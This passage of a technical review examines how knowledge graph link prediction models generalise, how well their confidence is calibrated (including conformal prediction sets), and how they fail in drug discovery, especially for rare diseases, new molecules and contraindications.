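Gul and Bhat then left out one graph at a time and used the other four to predict the ranking on it. They tested seven methods of combining metrics, and the agreement between predicted and actual rankings, measured by Kendall's tau, ranged from 0.27 to 0.44. A tau of 0.44 means that about 72% of the pairs of models are in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. The best methods correctly predicted the top model a quarter of the time, while a random choice among 20 models would be right 5% of the time.

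These figures probably overstate how well rankings transfer to an unrelated graph. FB15k-237 is a subset of FB15k, and WN18RR is a subset of WN18, so the predictions for four of the five graphs drew on a closely related graph. However, the scores come from different publications, and differences in tuning would disturb the rankings even if the models transferred perfectly, which could make the figures understate transfer.

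Tuning does not transfer well either. *Assessing the Effects of Hyperparameters on Knowledge Graph Embedding Quality* (2022) measured how strongly each training setting affects results on FB15k-237, WN18RR and UMLS. Vector length mattered on FB15k-237 but hardly at all on the other two, while the choice of loss function had the largest effect on UMLS. The correlation of these effects between any two graphs was at most 0.047, so knowing which settings matter on one graph barely helps predict which matter on another. *A Survey on Knowledge Graph Structure and Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2024) adds that sensitivity to settings also depends on the model.

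A user with a large graph can avoid much of this problem by tuning on part of that graph instead of relying on someone else's. *Start Small, Think Big* (2022) compared ways of doing this with little computation. Settings chosen on a densely linked core carried over to the whole graph much better than settings chosen on a random sample of triples. The core is what remains after repeatedly removing entities with few links, so this method may still favour settings that suit common entities.

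### Do noise tests transfer?

Many claims of robustness to noise come from tests on a single graph. *Knowledge Graph Completion with Mixed Geometry Tensor Factorization* (2025) added random links to WN18RR, up to 10% of the number of training triples, and found no significant drop in Hits@10 for its two models. Xiao and colleagues also used only WN18RR, both for the noise test described earlier and for a test on entities and relations absent from training, where MRR was 5.4% lower. By contrast, *Is Architectural Complexity Overrated?* (2025) reports that TransE lost 61% of its performance when random triples were added. Such results are comparable only when the model, graph and noise rate are the same.

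In the experiments described earlier that applied the same damage to several graphs, the losses varied greatly by graph. Random replacement lowered models' MRR twice as much on WN18RR as on FB15k-237, and plausible errors hurt DistMult about three times as much on FB15k as on FB15k-237.

The benefit of a remedy also varies between graphs. *Enhancing Large Language Models with Reliable Knowledge Graphs* (2025) tested AEKE, a method that detects errors using the attributes of entities as well as their links. With 15% noisy triples, AEKE improved results by 0.8% on FB15K-237, 1.2% on DB15K and 1.6% on YAGO15K. With 5% noise, the gains were 0.3%, 0.6% and 0.5%, so DB15K benefited most instead of YAGO15K.

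Density is one likely reason for these differences. Deleting 10% of the triples at random gives an entity with a single triple a 10% chance of losing its only link, while an entity with 37 triples, the average in FB15k-237, has practically no chance of losing them all. In Li's counts for WordNet, 7.8% of the word senses that WN18RR kept have a single triple, compared with 49.5% of those it excluded. The deletion would therefore remove the only triple of about 0.8% of the kept senses and about 5% of the excluded ones. A deletion test on WN18RR would miss most of this damage to the full graph, and real graphs such as NELL165 can be even sparser.

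## Can a model's confidence show which predictions to trust?

Benchmark averages are a weak guide to how a model will perform on an unfamiliar graph, and even a good average doesn't show which of the model's predictions are right. A user with a list of candidate drugs would like a probability for each one, to test the likely ones first. But link prediction models produce only scores, and turning scores into probabilities requires extra data and assumptions.

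### Why a score is not a probability

The usual conversion is the softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so the results sum to 1. In the TransE example, the scores for (bupropion, treats, ?) were 0 for depression, −1 for nicotine dependence and −3 or lower for the rest. The softmax gives depression 68% and nicotine dependence 25%. If every vector were twice as long, all the distances would double and the ranking would stay the same, but depression would get 88% and nicotine dependence 12%. Neither pair of percentages makes much sense, because bupropion treats both conditions and the softmax forces them to share a total of 100%.

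*Conformalized Answer Set Prediction for Knowledge Graph Embedding* (Zhu, Potyka and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that ranks the common cold above a cancer as a diagnosis. The ranking is the same whether both diagnoses are likely, neither is, or only the cold is, but the right treatment depends on which is true.

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities agree with the share of its predictions that are true. (This is confidence in a prediction, unlike the weights that CKRL attaches to training facts.) The expected calibration error measures the disagreement. It sorts predictions into groups by confidence and adds up

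(size of group / number of predictions) × |share true − average confidence|.

Suppose a model makes five predictions at a confidence of 0.9, of which three are true, and five at 0.3, of which two are true. The error is

0.5 × |0.6 − 0.9| + 0.5 × |0.4 − 0.3| = 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20.

Confidences can have a low error without showing which predictions to trust. If the model gave all ten predictions a confidence of 0.5, the error would be zero because five of the ten are true, but a user could no longer tell which predictions were more likely to be true.

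### Platt scaling, isotonic regression and the missing negatives

Platt scaling passes a score z through an S-shaped curve,

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(az + b))),

and fits a and b to predictions whose truth is known. With a = 2 and b = 1, a score of 0 becomes 0.73 and a score of −1 becomes 0.27. Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability never falls as the score rises. Suppose five predictions, from the lowest score to the highest, are false, true, false, true and true. The second and third are in the wrong order, so the method averages them and returns 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1.

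Both methods need false examples as well as true ones, so researchers usually make the closed-world assumption here too, treating triples that are not in the graph as false. The resulting probabilities can be about right on average and still wrong for new facts. Suppose 100 predictions have the same high score, the graph contains 90 of them, and five of the other ten are true. The method will learn a probability of 0.90, a little below the real share of 0.95. But someone looking for new facts keeps only the ten that are not in the graph. Half of those are true, so a confidence of 0.90 is far too high for this user.

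### What people found when they checked the predictions

In *Evaluating the Calibration of Knowledge Graph Embeddings for Trustworthy Link Prediction*, Safavi, Koutra and Meij (2020) measured calibration under both assumptions. They used FB15K-Wiki, a version of FB15k that has no inverse relations and whose entities also have Wikidata pages. They had the models predict the relation between two given entities because such questions usually have a single answer.

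In the closed-world test, a model's first choice counted as correct only if it matched the held-out relation. For the open-world test, the researchers collected first choices that were not in the graph and had a confidence of at least 0.8. Crowd workers then checked 1,152 of these triples against Wikidata or Wikipedia, with five workers per triple. The table gives the calibration error before and after vector scaling, a relative of Platt scaling that adjusts each relation's score separately before applying the softmax. TransH is a variant of TransE. A dash means the model made no predictions outside the graph with a confidence of at least 0.8.

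| Model | Closed-world error, before | Closed-world error, after | Open-world error, before | Open-world error, after | Open-world accuracy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 0.795 | 0.026 | – | 0.234 | 59% |
| TransH | 0.177 | 0.031 | – | 0.307 | 52% |
| DistMult | 0.104 | 0.018 | 0.618 | 0.344 | 51% |
| ComplEx | 0.055 | 0.024 | 0.540 | 0.291 | 58% |

TransE's large initial calibration error came from too little confidence. It was right 85% of the time, but its average confidence was about 5% because it gave nearly the same score to every relation. Vector scaling brought all four models, including TransE, within about three points of perfect calibration in the closed-world test.

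In the open-world test, only 55% of the calibrated models' predictions with a confidence of 80% or more were correct. DistMult, for instance, assigned 96% confidence to a triple linking the game designer Shigeru Miyamoto to a video game through a relation about architects. The two tests aren't quite comparable, because the open-world one covers only confident predictions. But a user looking for new facts makes the same selection, and the example with 100 predictions shows how it can lead to overconfidence. Safavi and colleagues also blame the use of unlisted triples as negatives during calibration. The closed-world test would have counted all these predictions as wrong, although more than half were true.

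The error also varied by relation, and it wasn't reliably lower for relations with more training data. The relation that links a language to the countries where it is spoken has 0.15% of the triples, and its error was below 4%. The relation that links a place to the place containing it has 2.3% of the triples, and its error was above 10%.

Well-calibrated confidences can still help people. In a second experiment, participants were asked to choose the right relation from five options suggested by a model. Those who saw the model's confidences were right 91.7% of the time and took 32 seconds per question, compared with 89.8% and 37 seconds for those who didn't. The group that saw the confidences didn't simply follow the model, whose top-ranked option was right on only 63% of the questions. However, one of the five options was always correct, whereas a list of proposed new facts may contain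 no true ones.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction needs no negatives. Instead of a probability for each candidate, it returns a set of candidates that contains the true answer with a chosen probability, such as 80%. With TransE, it works as follows:

1. Train the model and keep n true triples aside for calibration.
2. Compute the distance of each calibration triple and sort the distances.
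3. Take the distance at position 0.8 × (n + 1), rounded up, as the threshold.
4. For a new question, return every candidate whose distance is within the threshold.

Suppose nine calibration triples have distances of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.5 and 4.2. The threshold is the eighth distance, 1.5. For (bupropion, treats, ?), depression is at a distance of 0, nicotine dependence at 1 and the next candidate at 3, so the set contains only the first two. At 90%, the threshold is the ninth distance, 4.2, and the set grows to five of the six entities. At 95%, the threshold would be the tenth distance, but there are only nine, so the method has to return all six entities.

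This works because a new triple from the same source as the nine is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten are sorted by distance. It therefore has an 8 in 10 chance of being in the first eight. This holds even if the model is poor, although the sets will then be large.

The guarantee doesn't mean that each candidate in the set has an 80% chance of being true. If a disease has no effective drug, the method can still return a set of drugs for it.

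Zhu and colleagues tested conformal prediction at the 90% level. The table gives their results on FB15k, which has 14,951 entities. The softmax method adds candidates until their probabilities total 90%. The fixed list has the same length for every question, chosen so that it contains the right answer 90% of the time. The conformal sets also contained the right answer 90% of the time.

| Model | Softmax sets containing the answer | Length of fixed list | Average size of conformal set |
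|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 73% | 337 | 45 |
| RotatE | 71% | 408 | 42 |
| RESCAL | 58% | 394 | 73 |
| DistMult | 35% | 363 | 28 |
| ComplEx | 28% | 414 | 37 |
| ConvE | 45% | 386 | 44 |

The conformal sets are much smaller than the fixed lists because they can be short for easy questions. The table shows results for the best of three ways to measure how badly a triple fits, and the choice can greatly affect set size. On WN18, DistMult's sets averaged 2,245 entities with its raw scores and 1.5 after rescaling the scores for each question to run from 0 to 1.

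FB15k and WN18 are also the two graphs with the most leakage. Leakage doesn't affect the guarantee, but it makes many questions easy, so sets on a cleaner graph would probably be larger. The method needs little calibration data. On WN18, 500 triples gave sets of about 48 entities, nearly as small as the 46 from the whole validation set. Ten triples gave sets of 7,627 entities, because the 90% threshold is then the largest of the ten distances.

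### Averages over relations and over several steps

Sets that contain the answer 90% of the time on average can still do poorly on some relations. Suppose 90 of 100 questions concern a common relation and the other ten concern a rare one. If the sets contain the answer 95% of the time for the common relation and 45% of the time for the rare one, the overall share is still 90%.

In *Predicate-Conditional Conformalized Answer Sets for Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, Zhu, Hernández and colleagues (2025) measured how far each relation's share was from 90%. For DistMult on FB15k, the average gap was 10.3 points. A relation can exceed 90% by at most 10 points, so some relations must have been below 80%. Calibrating each relation separately reduced the gap to 2.3 points but increased the average set from 25 entities to 669, because rare relations have few calibration triples. The researchers' own method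 groups each rare relation with the most similar common one and drops candidates that rank too low. It had a gap of 2.4 points with an average of only 66 entities per set. For ConvE, this method increased set size more, from 91 to 429 entities.

Questions with several steps, such as which drugs act on a protein in a pathway linked to heart disease, are harder still. If each of three steps finds 90% of the right entities and the losses are independent, only 73% of the answers are found. In *ConRAD*, Horchidan, Zeiher and colleagues (2026) therefore choose the thresholds for all the steps together to meet one target for overall recall. When they hid 5% to 40% of the facts in three graphs, recall fell at most 4.6 points short of the target, which they attribute to the limited number of questions. With a weaker model, recall stayed within 1.7 points of the target, but the best precision on three-step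 questions fell from 0.93 to 0.70. The recall figures count only answers in the original graphs, so they don't reflect facts missing from those graphs.

*Certainty in Uncertainty*, by Zhu, Wu and colleagues, extends the approach to graphs whose facts have numerical scores, and returns an interval for the score of a new fact.

### When new questions differ from the calibration questions

All of these guarantees assume exchangeability, meaning the calibration questions and the new question could swap places without changing the probabilities. *Conformal Path Reasoning* (2026), which applies conformal prediction to question answering over knowledge graphs, assumes in its proof that all the questions come from the same source. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that exchangeability often fails in practice, and that the prediction sets may then contain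 the true answer less often than they should.

In the example with two relations, a user who asks about the rare relation half of the time would find the answer in 70% of the sets, and one who asks only about that relation would find it in 45%, although the stated coverage is 90%. Such a shortfall could easily occur with a random calibration sample, which consists mostly of facts about common entities. It could also occur when the graph changes after calibration.

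If only the mix of questions changes, weighting the calibration triples can correct for it. When the rare relation's share rises from 10% to 50%, each of its triples should count five times, and each of the others 0.56 times. Zhu and colleagues were working on such an extension in 2024. But the user has to know how the mix has changed, and questions of each kind must be as hard as before. The second condition is doubtful in the search for new facts. Himmelstein and colleagues' weaker results on clinical trials suggest that treatments already on record may be easier to predict than those still to be found.

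It is unclear how much the guarantee weakens on real knowledge graphs. Horchidan and colleagues warn that it can fail when questions suddenly shift to unfamiliar relations, but the experiments they cite concern nearest-neighbour search. A user with an external test set can check the guarantee by counting how many of the prediction sets contain the known answer.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

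A model's answers also depend on chance, because training starts from random vectors and uses random negatives. Two runs can have the same Hits@10 and still succeed on different questions. *Predictive Multiplicity of Knowledge Graph Embeddings in Link Prediction* (Zhu, Potyka and colleagues, 2024) measured how often this happens by retraining six models with different random seeds. For each model, it kept ten versions whose Hits@10 was at most one point below the original's. A version conflicts with the original on a question if only one of the two has the right answer in its top ten. The table gives the share of test questions on which at least one version conflicted with the original, and the same share after voting.

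| Model | WN18RR | WN18RR, after voting | FB15k-237 | FB15k-237, after voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 7.6% | 1.7% | 38.5% | 10.1% |
| RotatE | 19.5% | 5.1% | 16.3% | 3.7% |
| RESCAL | 24.8% | 8.4% | 37.5% | 9.8% |
| DistMult | 16.9% | 4.8% | 32.0% | 8.2% |
| ComplEx | 21.7% | 5.8% | 30.8% | 8.2% |
| ConvE | 22.2% | 6.8% | 34.0% | 8.5% |

These shares are high partly because a conflict with any of ten versions counts. The version that differed most from the original conflicted with it on 3% to 15% of the questions. *Link Prediction or Perdition* (2026) likewise found that high-scoring models give different predictions for individual triples when the random seed changes.

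Range voting, the method in the table, rescales each model's scores for a question to run from −1 to 1 and adds them across models. For example, scores of 0, −1 and −4 become 1, 0.5 and −1. Combining ten models this way removed 66% to 78% of the conflicts and slightly raised Hits@10 in all 12 cases. Counting only each model's first choice worked badly, cutting TransE's Hits@10 on WN18RR from 0.518 to 0.055, because most candidates received no votes. The main drawback of range voting is that it requires training ten models instead of one.

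Conflicts were more common for rare relations (a rank correlation of −0.35 with frequency) and slightly more common for rare entities (−0.11). Without labelled data, a user can retrain a model a few times and treat disagreement between the versions as a warning. Agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right, because the versions learn from the same graph and can share its errors. For example, ten versions of TransE trained on Hetionet would probably all rank the gene UBC highly for breast cancer.

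## Which failures matter in drug discovery?

A drug company that acted on the model's ranking of UBC for breast cancer would spend money on a poor target. Many other mistakes do little harm, because a chemist can dismiss an absurd suggestion at a glance. The most serious failure is that models that find known treatments well do far worse on rare diseases and on diseases with few known treatments, where people most need suggestions. It is also serious if a model confuses a drug that treats a disease with one that is merely linked to it or even harmful. Ordinary test scores may hardly reveal this.

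### From a ranked list to a clinical trial

Link prediction can help at several points in a discovery programme. For (?, associated with, breast cancer), a model ranks genes whose proteins a new drug might act on. For (new drug, binds, ?), it ranks proteins that the drug might affect. For (?, treats, nicotine dependence), it ranks existing drugs for a new use, known as repurposing. Specialists read the top of the list, discard candidates that are implausible or already known, and test a few in the laboratory. Those that pass enter clinical trials. Phase I mainly checks safety, Phase II tests for signs that the drug works, and Phase III tests it in many more patients.

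A false lead costs more the later it fails. *Pharmacology Knowledge Graphs* (Abo-Dahab, Hernandez and Arechiga Duran, 2026) cites a cost of $2 billion to $3 billion for developing a new drug and about $300 million for repurposing an old one. About 10% of new drugs that enter Phase I reach approval, compared with about 30% of repurposed ones. A repurposed drug has already passed safety tests, so the main remaining risk is that it doesn't work for the new disease. *THBKG* (Siu, Mudaliar and Cabrera, 2026) attributes 40% to 50% of efficacy failures in Phase II to a weak connection between the drug's target and the disease.

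A missed lead does the developer no visible harm, but it can leave patients without a treatment. *A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing* (Huang, Chandak and colleagues, 2024) reports that only 5% to 7% of the more than 7,000 rare diseases have a drug approved in the United States. It also lists bupropion among the drugs whose new uses were found by luck through off-label prescribing, in which doctors use a drug for a purpose that regulators have not approved.

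The best method depends on which of these errors someone wants to avoid. In *Drug-disease networks and drug repurposing*, Polanco and Newman (2025) built a network of 2,620 drugs, 1,669 diseases and 8,946 treatments. They hid a random 10% of the treatments, tested 16 methods on finding them, and repeated this 50 times. The table shows four of the methods. The AUC is the chance that a hidden treatment scores above an unlinked drug-disease pair.

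| Method | AUC | Correct among first 100 predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Number of known links | 0.721 | 4.7% |
| Similarity of diseases by shared drugs (Jaccard) | 0.863 | 56.9% |
| Singular value decomposition | 0.835 | 73.3% |
| Stochastic block model | 0.949 | 26.7% |

Singular value decomposition approximates the table of drugs and diseases with about 60 recurring patterns. The block model sorts drugs and diseases into groups and estimates how densely the groups connect. Polanco and Newman suggest that a developer would prefer singular value decomposition because more of its top predictions are right, while a researcher or patient concerned with one disease would prefer the block model because it misses fewer treatments. Still, an AUC of 0.949 means that the average hidden treatment ranks below about 5% of the 4.36 million unlinked pairs. That is about 220,000 pairs, too many for anyone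 to test.

This network contains only treatments, so a disease without one has no links on which these methods can base a prediction. The larger biomedical graphs also record genes, symptoms and side effects, which should make predictions for such diseases possible.

### Treatments for rare diseases

Brière and colleagues tested this with Orphanet, a database that lists 4,915 pairs of a drug and a rare disease it is meant for. They kept the pairs whose drug and disease both occur in a graph, which left 829 for ShepherdKG, 292 for BioKG and only 12 for Hetionet. Most of the pairs they dropped for ShepherdKG involve gene therapies, which that graph doesn't include. Some of the remaining pairs were already in the graphs (164 in ShepherdKG, 69 in BioKG and 3 in Hetionet), so the researchers deleted these before training.

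The table compares the results with those on ordinary test treatments drawn at random from the same graph. It uses the leakage-free versions of the graphs. GAT is a GNN that learns how much weight to give each neighbour.

| Graph | Model | MRR, ordinary test | MRR, Orphanet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShepherdKG | RESCAL | 0.27 | 0.016 |
| BioKG | GCNmax | 0.54 | 0.002 |
| BioKG | GAT | 0.43 | 0.006 |
| BioKG | GCNmean | 0.20 | 0.003 |
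| Hetionet | GAT | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| Hetionet | GCNmax | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Hetionet | GCNmean | 0.24 | 0.01 |

RESCAL was the best embedding model on ShepherdKG's Orphanet pairs. Someone who tested its first ten suggestions for each question would find the recorded answer for 46% of the ordinary test questions but only 3.1% of the Orphanet ones, which are about rare diseases. Even 3.1% is much better than guessing, because the test ranks each answer among all the entities in the graph. Hetionet's 12 pairs are too few to show much, but the sharp drop on the other two graphs is clear.

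Brière and colleagues also tried two cold-start splits, one for drugs and one for diseases. The table gives MRR on ShepherdKG.

| Model | Random split | Drugs without training treatments | Diseases without training treatments |
|---|---|---|---|
| RESCAL | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| ANALOGY | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

RESCAL still ranked the right answer in its top ten for 29% of the questions about drugs that had no treatments in the training data, so the graph's other links carry useful information. Scores declined similarly on BioKG, while some models on Hetionet scored higher on the cold-start splits than on the random split. But on the Orphanet pairs, no model trained on any of the three ShepherdKG splits had an MRR above 0.016.

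### Why did the models fail on rare diseases?

A shortage of known treatments is probably a large part of the explanation. As described earlier, the models are more accurate on drugs and diseases with more than ten training treatments, and 590 of the 844 treatments in ShepherdKG's ordinary test involve at least one such drug or disease. Drugs and diseases in the Orphanet pairs had significantly fewer training treatments than those in the ordinary test. The Orphanet drugs also had fewer links of any kind, with a median of 529 against 1,196 in the ordinary test, while the diseases differed less, with a median of 33 against 41.

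But the scarcity of training treatments for Orphanet's diseases can't fully explain RESCAL's low score on that dataset. In the cold-start test for diseases, the test diseases had no training treatments, yet RESCAL's MRR was 0.09, more than five times its score on Orphanet. Most of the drugs in the cold-start test probably still had other uses in the training data, whereas an Orphanet pair may join a drug and a disease that both lack treatment links in training. A split that withholds all treatment links for both the drug and the disease would show how much of the remaining gap this explains.

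The change of source may also lower the score even if the model has learned pharmacology. Of the 829 Orphanet pairs, 665 were not in ShepherdKG. If Orphanet lists a drug under a subtype of a disease and the graph's sources list it under the broader disease, a model that returns the broader disease gets no credit for a sensible answer. The compilers may also have used different standards for what counts as a treatment.

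The deletion of overlapping pairs seems less important. The 844 test treatments imply about 8,400 in the whole graph, so the 164 deleted pairs were about 2% of all treatments. However, some rare diseases may have lost their only recorded treatment, which a real user would have kept in the graph. Scoring the 164 deleted pairs separately from the other 665 would help distinguish the explanations. The graph's own sources had recorded the deleted pairs, so a poor score on them would be very unlikely to come from a difference between databases.

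Whatever the causes, someone looking for a rare-disease treatment could not have predicted these results from the random test. The cold-start tests came closer but still overestimated performance.

### Borrowing from similar diseases

TxGNN, the model that Huang and colleagues developed, tries to help diseases without treatments by using information about similar ones. It is a GNN trained on a version of PrimeKG, in which 92% of the diseases have no listed drug. To compare two diseases, it counts the genes, symptoms, environmental exposures and related diseases to which both are linked. It then averages the vectors of the most similar diseases, weighting each by its similarity:

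borrowed vector = Σ (similarity × disease vector) / Σ similarity.

Suppose an untreated disease shares six neighbours with disease A, whose vector is (4, 0), and two with disease B, whose vector is (0, 4). The borrowed vector is (6·(4, 0) + 2·(0, 4)) / 8 = (3, 1). TxGNN mixes this with the disease's own vector, in proportions that can leave the vectors of well-studied diseases largely unchanged. A drug that scores highly for disease A will therefore tend to score fairly highly for the untreated disease.

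Huang and colleagues compared TxGNN with eight other methods by area under the precision–recall curve. With a random split of drug–disease pairs, TxGNN reached 0.913 and the best alternative reached 0.873. When they instead withheld all treatments for randomly chosen diseases, TxGNN's lead grew to 19.0%.

Even that test can be too easy if a similar disease stays in the training data. For example, the same antidepressants treat depression and obsessive–compulsive disorder, so a model trained on the treatments for one can predict the treatments for the other. Huang and colleagues therefore withheld whole areas of medicine, such as cancers or diabetes-related diseases, along with some of the drugs' other links. TxGNN beat the best alternative in all nine areas, by 0.5% to 59.3%. The average gain was 25.7%, although the abstract gives 49.2%. In seven areas the best alternative was BioBERT, a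 language model trained on biomedical text that may have mentioned the withheld treatments.

These results look much better than those of Brière and colleagues, but the measures are not comparable. The area under the precision–recall curve depends heavily on how many false pairs a test includes. Suppose a model accepts 90% of true pairs and 5% of false ones. If the test has one false pair for each true one, 0.90/(0.90 + 0.05) = 95% of the accepted pairs are true. With 5,000 false pairs for each true one, roughly the ratio in Polanco and Newman's network, only 0.90/(0.90 + 250) = 0.4% are true. The best method on that network had an area under the curve of 0.20.

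Huang and colleagues also checked ten treatments that US regulators approved after TxGNN's data ended. The model ranked two of the ten in the top 5%, or about the top 400 of the graph's 7,957 drugs. Random ranking would place at least two of ten drugs there about 9% of the time, so this result is encouraging but weak.

BioPathNet takes another approach to diseases without treatments. It adapts NBFNet, which passes a signal along the links from the entity in the question, and trains it with false answers of the right type. In *BioPathNet*, Hu, Oleshko and colleagues (2024) used TxGNN's disease-area splits and report that their model matches or beats TxGNN. A model can therefore do well on these tests without borrowing from similar diseases as TxGNN does. Brière and colleagues tested neither model, so it is unclear whether either would avoid the collapse on Orphanet.

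### Molecules that are not in the graph

TxGNN can't score drugs that are absent from its graph, including every newly designed molecule. *MolBioKG* (Zhang, Shindo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of foscarbidopa, which regulators approved for Parkinson's disease in October 2024. A graph from before then would have no links for foscarbidopa but many for carbidopa, the older drug it derives from.

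MolBioKG uses a molecule's chemical structure to search 2.74 million known molecules for similar ones. It ranks them in four separate lists, comparing core ring frameworks, larger fragments, small chemical groups and local arrangements of atoms. Each molecule's score is the sum of 1/(c + rank) over the lists it appears in, where c is a constant. With c = 10, a molecule that ranks first in one list and tenth in another scores 1/11 + 1/20 = 0.14, while one that ranks second in a single list scores 0.08. MolBioKG then collects the targets and diseases linked to the highest-scoring molecules.

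The table compares its MRR on treatments with TxGNN's, using only drugs that TxGNN can score.

| What the test withholds | TxGNN | MolBioKG |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.656 | 0.750 |
| Drugs with the same core framework | 0.695 | 0.543 |
| Groups of drugs with similar fingerprints | 0.700 | 0.679 |
| Whole disease areas | 0.666 | 0.691 |

MolBioKG does worst when no training drug shares the test drug's framework, which is also when a chemist would most need help. Oddly, TxGNN does slightly better on every harder split than on the random one. One possible reason is that the tested version had already learned some of the withheld treatments, since both PrimeKG and this test take treatments from DrugCentral. The table is therefore weak evidence that TxGNN generalises to new disease areas.

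A second test by Zhang and colleagues is closer to real use. They restricted the graph and the collection of molecules to data from June 2011, then tested the method on 199 drugs approved between 2012 and 2024. A language model used the evidence from each drug's relatives to list diseases and targets. The table gives the share of correct answers that appeared in these lists. A language model also judged whether each answer appeared.

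| Information used | Diseases found | Targets found |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with structure only | 18.6% | 14.5% |
| Language model with random graph entries | 18.1% | 11.5% |
| Graph relatives without a language model | 10.5% | 16.1% |
| Language model with graph relatives | 23.9% | 26.9% |

Relevant graph evidence helped, but even the best combination missed about three quarters of the answers. The 2011 cut-off applies only to the graph, not to the language model, gpt-oss-120b, whose training data may include text about these drugs written after their approval. Only the third row rules this out, and there the system found about a tenth of the diseases.

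Chemical structure may matter less for drugs the graph already covers. Abo-Dahab and colleagues trained a GNN on drug–protein links up to 2022 and tested it on later ones. Removing the part that processes the drugs' structures raised the area under the precision–recall curve from 0.563 to 0.579, but on treatments it lowered Hits@10 from 0.862 to 0.804. The researchers had moved test links back into the training data if the drug or protein had no other training links. Their result therefore doesn't apply to new molecules, for which structure may be the only information available.

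Gaps in the graph did more harm than removing the structures. With only a quarter of the training data, the drug–protein score fell to 0.432. With all the data, making the model almost three times as large lowered the score slightly, to 0.535.

### Judging a decision by what people knew then

A company deciding in 2016 whether to continue developing a drug had only the evidence available then. A graph built in 2026 includes papers that exist because the company went ahead, so a model trained on it can appear to predict the decision, even when the triples are split at random into training and test sets.

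Even a study that sets a cut-off date may not apply it to every relation. Abo-Dahab and colleagues describe a strict split between data up to 2022 and data from 2023 to 2025. But their source database, ChEMBL, doesn't date its drug uses, so they had to split the treatment links at random. They acknowledge that this may inflate the scores. Their GNN scored 0.563 on the time-ordered protein links and 0.818 on the treatment links. The two tasks also differ in other ways, so the gap doesn't measure any inflation from the random split.

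THBKG, the graph that Siu and colleagues built, gives nearly every link a date. It has 110,396 entities and 11.1 million links, and a user can recover the graph as it stood before any chosen year. This is a much larger change than the removal of a few recent facts. The graph had only 1.26 million dated links up to 2005, and links from genetic and other causal evidence grew from about 20,000 to 1.76 million by 2025. (The dates are imperfect because some databases record when a curator entered a study and not when it appeared.)

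The researchers used this graph to predict clinical progress. For each target-disease pair that entered Phase II, they gave a model only earlier evidence, and the model had to predict whether a Phase III trial would follow within three years. The test had 7,193 pairs, of which 9.3% advanced. The main measure was relative success, the advancement rate among top-ranked pairs divided by the rate among the rest. For example, if 4 of the top 10 pairs advance and 42 of the other 490 do, relative success is 0.40/0.086 = 4.7.

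| Method | Relative success, top 10 | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Existing association score (Open Targets) | 2.58 | 0.55 |
| Regression on direct evidence | 2.65 | 0.57 |
| CompGCN | 2.00 | 0.52 |
| R-GCN | 3.36 | 0.59 |
| GATv2 with strength and recency of evidence | 4.48 | 0.61 |

The figures for relative success are averages over 13 areas of medicine. The last three methods are GNNs. Of ten GNN variants, GATv2 performed best at the top of the list, but the differences between the leading variants were uncertain. The AUCs are all close to 0.5, the value for guessing, so the models can't sort the whole list reliably, although they can help someone choose a few promising programmes.

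The advantage came from pairs with no earlier evidence connecting the target directly to the disease, which made up 73% of the test. On these, the strongest GNNs had a relative success of 4.7 to 6.0, while the regression did worse than guessing. For example, little direct evidence linked the gene IL17F to psoriatic arthritis by 2016. But a drug against the same target had already succeeded in a psoriasis trial, and the model could follow links from psoriasis to psoriatic arthritis. Across all pairs, the GNNs' gain over the regression wasn't statistically significant.

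It is less clear that a GNN can help with a new target. Only 170 test pairs had a target that had never entered Phase II for any disease. Relative success on these was about 1.2 for the best GNN and 0.8 for the regression, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Siu and colleagues warn that a model trained on past decisions may learn which targets companies like to pursue. Sponsors also decide which drugs move to Phase III, so reaching it does not prove that a drug works. Such a model could therefore predict investment well but miss an effective drug for a neglected target.

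### When "treats" only means "is linked to"

A link between a drug and a disease can mean that the drug treats the disease, causes it, or is dangerous for people who have it. In the small graph about bupropion, varenicline *treats* nicotine dependence and *causes* terminal insomnia. A model that ignored these labels might suggest varenicline as a treatment for terminal insomnia.

In *Elucidating the semantics-topology trade-off for knowledge inference-based pharmacological discovery*, Sosa, Neculae and colleagues (2024) measured how much models depend on such labels. They used part of Hetionet and GNBR, a graph that a program extracted from the abstracts of medical papers. They gave random labels to the links whose relations they were not trying to predict, retrained the models and measured the loss of accuracy in predicting treatments. They then repeated the experiment after removing three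 quarters of each graph's triples, mainly those that involved highly connected entities.

| Graph | Model | Loss from random labels, full graph | Loss from random labels, thinned graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNBR | TransE | 16% | 30% |
| GNBR | RotatE | 2% | 22% |
| Hetionet | TransE | 34% | 75% |
| Hetionet | RotatE | 23% | 60% |

On the full GNBR graph, RotatE predicted treatments almost as well with meaningless labels. The labels mattered much more when there were fewer highly connected entities. Thinning the graphs without regard to degree had a much smaller effect: RotatE's loss from meaningless labels rose from 2% to 7% on GNBR and from 23% to 28% on Hetionet. This difference supports the researchers' explanation that a model can rely on which entities have many links, the same shortcut that gave UBC its high ranks.

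The metric may understate the damage because it depends on the average rank of the correct answers. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one. With GNBR's 44,000 entities, a fall from 0.95 to 0.93, or about 2%, would move the average rank from roughly 1,100 to 1,500. Many correct answers could drop out of the top ten without changing that average much. The experiment also kept the label *treats* in place, so it doesn't directly measure how often a model proposes a harmful drug.

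Contraindications are a likely source of such proposals, because a drug can affect the biology of a disease in the wrong direction. Doctors avoid giving bupropion to people with epilepsy, for example, because it can cause seizures. TxGNN scores drug–disease pairs with DistMult's formula and converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. It uses one vector to score treatments and another to score contraindications. Suppose these vectors are (1, 0.5) and (0.8, 0.7), the drug is (2, 1) and the disease is (1, 2). The treatment score is 2·1·1 + 1·0.5·2 = 3, and the contraindication score is 2·0.8·1 + 1·0.7·2 = 3. Both convert to 0.95, so the model rates the drug as equally likely to treat the disease and to be contraindicated for it.

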